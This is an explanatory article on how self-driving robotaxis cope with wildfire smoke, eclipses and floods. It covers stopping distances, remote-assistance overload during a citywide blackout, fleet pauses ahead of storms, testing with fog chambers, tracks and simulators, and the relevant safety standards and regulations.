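These speeds are for stationary obstacles. If two cars approach each other in the same lane, each must stop within half the visible distance, so with 50 metres of visibility each can drive at no more than about 49 km/h.

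A car's speed should depend on how far away it can detect the hardest-to-detect object that matters, which may be a much shorter distance than the visibility. In the denser version of the 50-metre plume, a lidar would detect a pedestrian in a dark coat only within about 18 metres, so the car would have to drive at no more than 40 km/h to stop in time. If it drove at 72 km/h, based on the visibility, it would still be travelling at about 64 km/h when it reached the pedestrian.

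A car approaching a smoke plume can treat the edge of the smoke as an obstacle. At 50 km/h, the car needs 26 metres to stop, so its monitor must recognise the plume from at least that far away.

### Why stopping in smoke can be dangerous

In a post about weather, Waymo (2019) acknowledged that in some conditions no driver, human or machine, should be on the road. A robotaxi caught in them should reach a minimal risk condition, or safe stop, though the safest place available may still be risky.

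Suppose a robotaxi stops in its lane in smoke where people can see 20 metres, and a human driver follows at 60 km/h. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver travels 25 metres before braking, so they hit the robotaxi at full speed. If the robotaxi had hazard lights 100 times as bright as the smoke, the driver could see them from about 43 metres and, braking at 6 metres per second squared, would hit it at 27 km/h. Other robotaxis with good radar might avoid hitting it, but most traffic near a fire won't be robotaxis.

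A stopped car can also block a fire engine, and it leaves any passengers to choose between sitting in the smoke and walking through traffic that can't see them. Driving slowly out of the smoke may be better. At 10 km/h, a car crosses a 30-metre plume in 11 seconds. But the plume's width may be unknown, and there may be firefighters inside it. Reversing, as the Zoox car did with remote guidance, takes the car back to air that was clear when it drove through, but exposes it to traffic from behind.

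Pulling over is the usual compromise, but it also requires perception. During flash floods in Atlanta on 20 May 2026, a Waymo carrying a video journalist tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, as she recounts in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). It later drove into water twice more. A car that can't see through smoke would have at least as much trouble choosing a safe place to stop, so it should choose one while it can still see.

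### When many cars need help at once

When a robotaxi's software is uncertain how to proceed, the car can contact remote assistance staff, who advise it but don't drive it directly. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these staff are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. According to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), they respond within seconds on average, and the car can reject their advice.

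Seventy people can support thousands of cars if the cars have problems at different times. On 20 December 2025, hundreds of cars in San Francisco had the same problem at once, after a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm first, and wait until they get confirmation.

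The next month, Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual number and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

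The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside assistance. Over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and someone had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most 63 cases. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. So the driving software coped with most intersections, but the cars still added to the gridlock.

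A simplified example shows how this can happen, using invented numbers except for the 70 agents. If each car needs advice after every two minutes of driving, and each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds, the agents can answer 140 requests a minute, enough for about 350 cars. With 800 cars, each gets an answer only once every 5.7 minutes (800 / 140), so it drives for two minutes and is stationary for the other 3.7. If the cars needed advice only after every ten minutes of driving, the same agents could support all 800 without a queue.

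Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can act sooner. Its staff can also now mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

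Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with their base, and that 63 cars stopped in intersections. Waymo's filing mentions only slow responses. The difference matters for wildfires, which can also damage power lines and phone masts. Extra agents can't help a car that can't reach them, so the car needs to be able to pull over without permission.

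Smoke would be harder for remote agents than the blackout was. At a dark traffic light, the cameras still had a clear view that an agent could check. In dense smoke, the agent would see only the same grey image that the car's cameras capture. Agents could still help with information from elsewhere, such as the fire's location or the view from a car outside the smoke.

During an eclipse, crowds and traffic are more likely than the darkness to cause requests for help, and the company can schedule extra staff for the day.

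Mass stoppages also have causes other than blackouts. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor called for state rules on robotaxis in emergencies and at major events after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July.

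### Pausing the fleet before the weather arrives

An operator can avoid most of these problems by taking its cars off the road in time. Floods provide the best record of how this works, because Waymo paused for them repeatedly in 2025 and 2026:

| Date and place | What prompted the pause |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025, San Francisco | An official flash flood warning |
| 21 May 2026, Atlanta | Cars that had driven into floodwater the day before |
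| May 2026, Dallas and Houston | A forecast of severe weather |
| 18 November 2026, San Francisco | Flooded streets, with cars already stuck |
| 23 November 2026, San Francisco | Forecasts of storms and very high tides, and official advice to avoid travel |

The first pause, in San Francisco, followed a National Weather Service warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). Such warnings can come too late. In Atlanta, roads flooded before the weather service issued any alert (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). Waymo said official alerts are only one of the signals it uses, but evidently none of the others stopped its cars in time.

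By then Waymo was already recalling 3,791 vehicles, after floodwater in San Antonio swept an empty car into a creek on 20 April. It had no finished fix, so it first restricted where and when the cars could drive, based on the risk of flooding on faster roads. Operators could sensibly do the same for smoke. If they know their software can't yet recognise a hazard, they can narrow the cars' operational design domain until it can.

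Waymo monitored the November storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before suspending the service at about 11 am on the 18th. A smaller fleet means fewer stranded cars, but each car still driving faces the same flooding. At least five got stuck, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger said staff needed half an hour to move her car remotely to the right-hand lane.

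Five days later, Waymo paused service at 4 am, before the next storms arrived, and planned to return gradually as the weather improved. The company said that responsible operation "means knowing when to stay off the roads", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

Some forecast storms do little damage, so pausing early can deprive people of rides unnecessarily. If *C* is the harm from a pause and *L* is the harm from being caught on the road, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of being caught exceeds *C* / *L*. An operator that considers being caught 20 times as bad as an unnecessary pause should stop at a probability of 5 per cent. In a wildfire, *C* also includes the harm to people who might need a robotaxi to leave the area.

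The timing of an eclipse is known exactly in advance, so an operator can finish its trips and park its cars before totality. If darkness is its only concern, it can resume within minutes. Avoiding the eclipse traffic would mean staying parked much longer, because most of the extra fatal crashes around the 2017 eclipse happened in the hours after it.

Regional haze also gives some warning, usually enough for the operator to slow the fleet or keep it out of the worst areas. Smoke from a burning building or vehicle may appear without warning. The operator could use emergency dispatch data if the city shares them, but otherwise the first report may come from the first car to reach the smoke. If that car recognises the plume and stops before entering it, the operator can redirect every car behind it.

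## How do operators test for conditions they cannot schedule?

Operators test with old recordings, fog chambers, closed tracks and simulation instead of a real eclipse or fire. Fog chambers contain real particles but leave little room to drive. Simulation has no space limit, but it can include only the smoke that programmers know how to model. Companies publish much more about fog and snow than about smoke, and very little about eclipses.

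### Why more miles are not enough

Suppose 100 robotaxis drive through three minutes of totality without a failure. Together they have driven for five hours. If failures happen at random at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is exp(−*λT*). Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper 95 per cent confidence limit:

*λ* = ln(20) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

By the rule of three, five car-hours without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/5, or 0.6 failures per car-hour, which is one for every 100 minutes of driving. To lower the limit to one failure in 10,000 car-hours, the operator would need 600,000 cars to each drive for three minutes in the moon's shadow without a failure.

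Even 0.6 is optimistic, because cars with the same software under the same sky don't fail independently. If the results of any two cars have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* cars provide about as much evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 100 cars count as about nine, and the limit rises to 6.5 failures per car-hour. If the cars always succeed or fail together, they count as one, and the limit is 60.

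Ordinary driving can provide evidence about smoke, but slowly. Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million driverless miles. If cars met one dense plume every five million miles, a rate invented for illustration, those miles would include about 40 plumes. A perfect record in all 40 would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 7 per cent. The miles also cover many versions of the software. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a software change can require new evidence, and that road tests expose other people to the failures testers are looking for.

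### Searching old recordings

A fleet may already have recorded smoke without anyone noticing. Zoox (2026) uses machine learning to pick rare and safety-critical moments out of its driving logs, then runs its latest software on them. Waymo's cars estimate visibility as they drive, so its engineers could search for every stretch where visibility fell below, say, 100 metres. Waymo already uses its fleet's weather data to check and improve its weather simulations.

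Eclipse recordings are easy to find. A company that had cars in Dallas on 8 April 2024 needs only the time and the cars' positions to retrieve its footage of totality.

Smoke is harder to find, because a search can miss the same smoke the car missed. Suppose a fleet met 40 plumes. Its software recognised 30 and handled them all well, but didn't recognise the other ten and drove in. A search based on the software's labels would return 30 successes and no failures, although the true failure rate was 25 per cent. Searching by the times and places of fire department callouts would avoid this, because those records don't depend on what the car detected.

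If a search finds no smoke, engineers can look for fog, steam or dust instead, and they can use dusk in place of totality. These scenes are real, but they don't match the target conditions exactly, because fog droplets are larger than smoke particles and most cars have their lights on at dusk.

### Fog chambers and test tracks

Bijelic and colleagues tested their lidars in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand that is 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2 metres high, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019). In a typical test, described in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), nozzles spray fine water droplets until visibility falls to 10 metres. The fog then evaporates over about ten minutes while instruments record visibility as it climbs past 300 metres, so a single run tests a sensor across the whole range of fog densities.

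A robotaxi needs at least 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so this chamber has almost no room for one to approach an obstacle at that speed. Tests in it can show what a sensor detects but not how a car drives. CARISSMA, a German test centre, has a larger hall with 1,260 square metres for fog tests. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes tests there in which both the car and the pedestrian, a dummy, stayed still. The researchers set visibility to 20 metres and then to 6, the densest fog the hall can produce.

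They also put repeatability ahead of resemblance to natural fog. This suits comparisons between two sensors, which need identical conditions, but makes the results less useful for predicting how either sensor will perform on a street.

Artificial weather can also differ from the setting on the machine. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, quote measurements of artificial rain at both sites:

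| Site | Rain setting (mm per hour) | Measured rain (mm per hour) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA (outdoor) | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA (outdoor) | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA (outdoor) | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| Clermont-Ferrand | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| Clermont-Ferrand | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| Clermont-Ferrand | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| Clermont-Ferrand | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A company that tested its cars at CARISSMA's setting of 50 and approved them for rain of 50 millimetres an hour would have tested them in only 31 millimetres an hour. The rain also varies from place to place under a single setting, as Xia and colleagues found by measuring it at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. They recommend describing a test by the rain along the sensor's line of sight. They also cite an experiment in which a lidar lost points as the rain increased but recovered some at the highest setting,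 apparently because the operators had changed the nozzles.

Tests in smoke would need the same care, since smoke drifts and thins within seconds. A tester could place light-beam instruments along the road to measure visibility at several points while the car approaches.

Neither chamber's fog closely matches smoke, which can absorb light and may block a laser less than fog does. A lidar that passes a fog test may well have enough range in pale smoke of the same visibility, but the test provides no evidence about colours or black smoke.

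Closed tracks have more space than test chambers. Zoox says it uses them to stage scenes that are difficult to simulate accurately and seldom appear in its logs, including scenes that are hard on perception. Nuro, another self-driving company, has a track in Las Vegas for events too rare or dangerous to capture on public roads. A useful smoke test would cost little compared with building a track. It would need a few smoke canisters, a parked fire engine and a dummy in a dark coat, with no cones. The tester would measure how far from the smoke the car begins to brake, and repeat the test in different winds.

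Dimmable lamps in an indoor hall could reproduce the drop in light during the last minute before totality. This setup would test a camera's exposure software well, but it wouldn't recreate a bright horizon in every direction or a crowd looking up.

### Replaying drives with darkness or smoke added

Engineers can run new software on an old recording to see whether it detects more than the old software did. They can also darken the images or add smoke to them first. This costs little and preserves the real street, parked cars and pedestrians.

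A recording doesn't respond to the software. If Zoox replays the June 2026 drive in Las Vegas, the new software may order the car to brake 30 metres before the smoke, but the recorded car will still drive in. The replay can show whether the decision comes early enough, but not how the rest of the drive would have gone, because the cameras never recorded the scene from a stopped car. Results on recordings can also differ from results on the road. In the test drives by Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, the worst corruptions on recordings were not the worst on the road.

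The added fog or smoke can be wrong too. *FogDrive* uses the standard haze equation for its camera images and the ETH Zurich fog simulator for its lidar data. It leaves its radar data unaltered, on the grounds that simulated fog would add an effect that real fog doesn't have on radar.

*SynFog* (2024) tested the haze equation directly. The researchers filled a small chamber with fog, covered it with black cloth and lit it with lamps to imitate night. They photographed it every second as the fog cleared, measured the fog's density with a laser, and built an exact virtual copy of the chamber. A detailed simulation of the light's path through the fog matched how the red, green and blue values in the real photographs changed as the fog grew denser, but the standard equation didn't. This is probably because the equation assumes that light arrives evenly from all around, as from a bright sky, whereas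 lamps light some parts of the fog far more than others. The same problem arises on a smoky street at night, where headlamps and flashing emergency lights light the smoke unevenly.

Lidar simulation has a similar gap. *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions* checks its simulator against real chamber tests in rain and fog, but has no matching experiments for its snow, dust and polluted-air scenarios. The simulator's implausible prediction for moderately polluted air, the scenario most like smoke, was therefore not checked against real data.

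Operators can combine real driving with simulated hazards on a test track. *The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) describes how the truck developer Waabi does this by altering a truck's sensor data while it drives on a closed course. Applied to smoke, the method would test real brakes and real delays without exposing anyone to smoke, but its realism would depend on how accurately the simulation reproduced the smoke.

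### Simulators and world models

In a full simulation, the car's actions change what its sensors receive next, so engineers can trace how a mistake leads to a crash. Zoox automatically searches for the combinations of conditions most likely to cause a simulated collision, then generates variations on the worst ones. Qi Hommes, who leads system design and safety assurance at Zoox, told The Robot Report that the company's engineers also put unexpected events from the road into the simulator and vary them extensively.

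A search like this finds combinations of conditions that no engineer wrote down, but it can only combine conditions the simulator can vary. If the simulator can vary traffic, speed and rain but not smoke, the search will never test the car in smoke, even over a billion simulated miles.

World models are meant to widen the range of material that simulations can draw on. They are neural networks that generate a scene moment by moment in response to what the car does. In February 2026 Waymo announced one based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data in the format of its own sensors. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and other traffic, or describe a scene in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo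 car would have sensed.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a car "driving out of a raging fire". Waymo also shows one scene at six times of day and in five kinds of weather. None of these shows an eclipse, and Waymo doesn't mention smoke by name.

A world model could be especially useful for simulating an eclipse. Many people have filmed totality, so a model trained on enough videos may reproduce the dark sky, the bright horizon and the spectators. The car's lidar data would hardly change, so the model would only need to make the camera images realistic.

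Smoke is harder to simulate. The model may have learned how smoke looks from many videos, but those videos contain no lidar data. If Waymo has few lidar recordings from inside a plume, the false points and missing cars in the simulated lidar data are educated guesses. Waymo also doesn't mention radar among the model's outputs, although a car would rely most on radar in dense smoke. Dashcam footage of wildfires would make the camera images more realistic, but the model would still generate the lidar data.

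Engineers can check such a simulation by repeating it on a track. Waymo (2020) described verifying its simulator this way for ordinary scenarios, recreating on a track ones its cars had already completed in simulation. For smoke, engineers could use smoke canisters and a few parked vehicles, then compare the distance at which the car detects each vehicle on the track and in simulation.

Simulating a hazard also doesn't guarantee that cars can handle it. Within months of publishing the simulated flood, Waymo suspended service in several cities because its cars had driven onto flooded roads, Semafor reported. The company hasn't disclosed whether it had used simulated floods to approve the software on those cars. The real floods may also have looked different from the simulated one, which completely submerged a street and had furniture floating in it. A flooded lane at night can look merely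 wet.

### Does simulation miss what nobody imagined?

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman compares rare events to lottery prizes. A sample of a million tickets will probably contain no jackpot, even though the jackpot matters most. Driving has an enormous number of different rare events, many of them new combinations of familiar things. He expects generative AI to help with some of these combinations, but not enough.

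Fixing rare events one at a time is slow, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event, and each happens once in a billion miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would meet about 20 of them every week. If engineers permanently fixed each kind the first time it occurred, they would have fixed about 1,000 after a year, and the fleet would still meet about 18 a week.

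This objection applies less to smoke and eclipses themselves than to what comes with them. Eclipses are predictable, and seven years before the Zoox recall, Waymo (2019) listed smoke among the things that hinder visibility. Engineers are more likely to overlook a detail, such as a fire scene with smoke but no cones, or a dark street full of unlit cars. The bigger worry with dense smoke is that a simulator may include it but get the sensor data wrong.

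Raquel Urtasun, who founded Waabi, replies that developers can measure how realistic a simulator is. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, recreates real drives in simulation, runs the same software in both and compares the paths:

realism = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100

Waabi's simulator scored 99.7. If the distance is relative to the length of the drive, that is a gap of 60 centimetres over 200 metres. Urtasun argues that measuring this gap is a better test than comparing totals, such as the number of times the car brakes hard, because the same total can have different causes. For example, the car might be braking for scraps of tyre in the real world but for nonexistent pedestrians in the simulator.

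The score is good evidence for the situations it covers, but the five examples Waabi published are lane changes, merges and an exit ramp. Each pair also consists of a real drive and a simulated copy of it, so Waabi could produce a score for smoke only after driving a truck up to real or artificial smoke. A score from clear weather doesn't indicate what the score for smoke would be.

A simulated car and a real car can also follow the same path for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared pairs of real and synthetic scenes to find which parts of each image determined a perception model's output. In all three models they tested, similar outputs and similar-looking images were at best weak and inconsistent signs that a model had used the same evidence in both scenes. Even when the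 evidence is the same, a match can leave gaps. If both cars stop at a smoky fire scene because they detect cones, their paths match, but neither test shows what would happen at a fire without cones.

Few researchers check every step from sensor data to crashes. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: what the sensors and perception produced, how the driving software behaved, how the vehicle moved, and whether the outcome was safe. The reviewers distinguish false confidence, when simulated driving is easier than real driving, from false alarms, when a simulator produces failures that wouldn't happen on the road. Hommes described a false alarm in which a pedestrian suddenly appeared in front of a simulated Zoox car.

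Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, described perception as particularly difficult to test. They added that a simulator good enough to test planning may be unsuitable for testing sensors. A lidar test depends on how each pulse scatters, while planning software needs only a signal that the road is blocked.

### What operators have published

Waymo has published the most about weather. Its *A fog blog* (2021) describes sending cars around San Francisco with extra instruments that measure the density of fog droplets. Waymo used the data to train its sensors to recognise fog and to simulate fog for days when there was none. Its pictures compare a visibility of 500 metres, which it calls very foggy, with one of 1,300 metres, which doesn't look foggy at all. A pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 68 per cent of their contrast when visibility is 500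 metres, but 2 per cent in a plume where visibility is 50 metres. Waymo didn't state the densest fog it had tested.

The company mentions wildfire smoke in that post only as something that fog can trap. In the 2019 post, it said it was designing its cars to use radar and lidar in dust storms.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) covers rain, fog and sandstorms but focuses on snow. Before offering rides in winter, Waymo drove tens of thousands of miles in snowy places, practised losing grip on closed courses and tested its hardware in a snow chamber. It then used simulation for events such as New Orleans' once-in-a-century snowfall. Of the events in these accounts, that snowfall is the most like an eclipse, because it is rare and the cars have not driven in such conditions there. But Waymo could draw on real snow from Michigan and New York, while no place has eclipses regularly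 enough to be used in the same way.

Zoox published its safety case framework in August 2026, within a month of recalling its software over smoke. Its main measure is the expected number of miles between collisions, injuries or deaths, which it compares with the figure for human drivers. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that Zoox has driven only three million miles, so its figure relies more on analysis than on mileage. Hommes told Axios that the company had checked its predictions against those miles and was now quite confident in them.

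Smoke can barely affect a measure like this. Suppose a fleet has one collision per million miles in normal driving, meets a smoke plume every five million miles, drives into each one and crashes one time in 20. Smoke would then add one collision per 100 million miles, and the overall figure would drop from 1,000,000 miles per collision to about 990,000. Zoox recognises the general problem and has a separate set of rare collision-avoidance scenarios, in which its software must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver in simulation. It doesn't disclose whether any of them involve smoke.

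| Publication | Conditions it covers | Smoke | Eclipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, weather (2019) | Fog, dust, snow, heavy rain | Named as a hazard, with no test described | No |
| Waymo, fog (2021) | Fog | Only as something fog can trap | No |
| Waymo, all-weather driving (2025) | Rain, fog, sandstorms, snow, ice | No | No |
| Waymo, world model (2026) | Snow, floods, a tornado, a fire | Not by name | No |
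| Zoox, safety case (2026) | No specific weather | No | No |

Companies don't publish every test, so these gaps are only weak evidence that the tests don't exist. In NHTSA's recall form, Zoox described the update as improving an existing ability to detect heavy smoke. But in a statement quoted in TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, it said the update improved the detection of emergency scenes "by adding the ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke". Zoox may have had nothing to test before June if the ability was new, but if it already existed, the tests had failed to expose its limits.

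### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards caused by a system's shortcomings rather than malfunctions, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazards, the developer makes changes and tests them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer also has to search for unknown hazards, for example by driving in varied places, analysing how the sensors could fail or running randomised simulations. The standard aims to make both groups small enough, since nobody can prove that the unknown group is empty. Dense smoke has been a known hazard for years, so a developer has to test for it deliberately rather than wait to encounter it.

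ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for describing an operational design domain, the conditions in which a self-driving car is designed to operate. It covers road layout, other traffic and environmental conditions, including light and airborne particles such as fog, dust and smoke. A company could use it to state, for instance, that its cars may drive in smoke only if visibility exceeds 200 metres. A limit on measured light would also apply during an eclipse. The standard doesn't specify which conditions a company should allow.

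Excluding a condition is often easier than testing for it. *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions* cites a Level 3 system, approved for up to 95 km/h in Germany, that isn't available at night or in cold, fog, rain or snow. Excluded conditions still require tests. If a robotaxi may not drive in smoke, for example, the operator has to show that the car recognises smoke in time to stay out of it.

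UL 4600 is a US standard for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Koopman led the writing of its first version. It requires developers to justify their claims and consider long lists of possible hazards, but doesn't prescribe tests or pass marks. For smoke, the main claim might be that the car never enters a plume it can't see through. That depends on narrower claims: that the car recognises a plume from at least 26 metres away at 50 km/h, does so at night as well as by day, and doesn't rely on cones or flashing lights. A reviewer can then ask for the test that supports each claim.

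Waymo treats the decision to launch a service as a judgement about whether any unreasonable risk remains (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle, 2023). In *Safe to deploy* (2025), the company lists twelve criteria for launching and accepts that no single measure can settle the question. Using several measures is sensible for smoke, because every available test has a different weakness. The approach also relies heavily on Waymo's own judgement, so outsiders need to see the evidence to know whether that judgement was sound.

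### What the law requires

US developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough because there is no federal performance test, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). TTNews reports that NHTSA hopes to finalise its planned competency standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Until then, companies are mainly required to report problems after they occur.

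States can add their own requirements. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars required companies to list common conditions, such as fog and snow, in which their cars could not drive reliably.

Under European and British law, more of the work happens before approval. A 2022 EU regulation requires a manufacturer to define where and when its automated system can drive, and the authorities check its documents and test the vehicle. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must show that the simulation is credible. The car must also detect the limits of its operational design domain and stop safely if necessary. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers would slow down for smoke or stay out of it, so the standard covers smoke even without a dedicated test. The government planned to bring the full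 system into force in 2027.

In 2023, China began a pilot programme for Level 3 and Level 4 cars that required manufacturers to pass tests and a safety assessment before their cars could drive on designated roads. Xia and colleagues note that the United Nations body coordinating vehicle rules recommends combining simulation, track tests and road tests.

Regulators can also withdraw permission to drive when testing has missed a problem. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Construction zones are far more common than smoke or eclipses, and Waymo could have rehearsed them on a track at any time.
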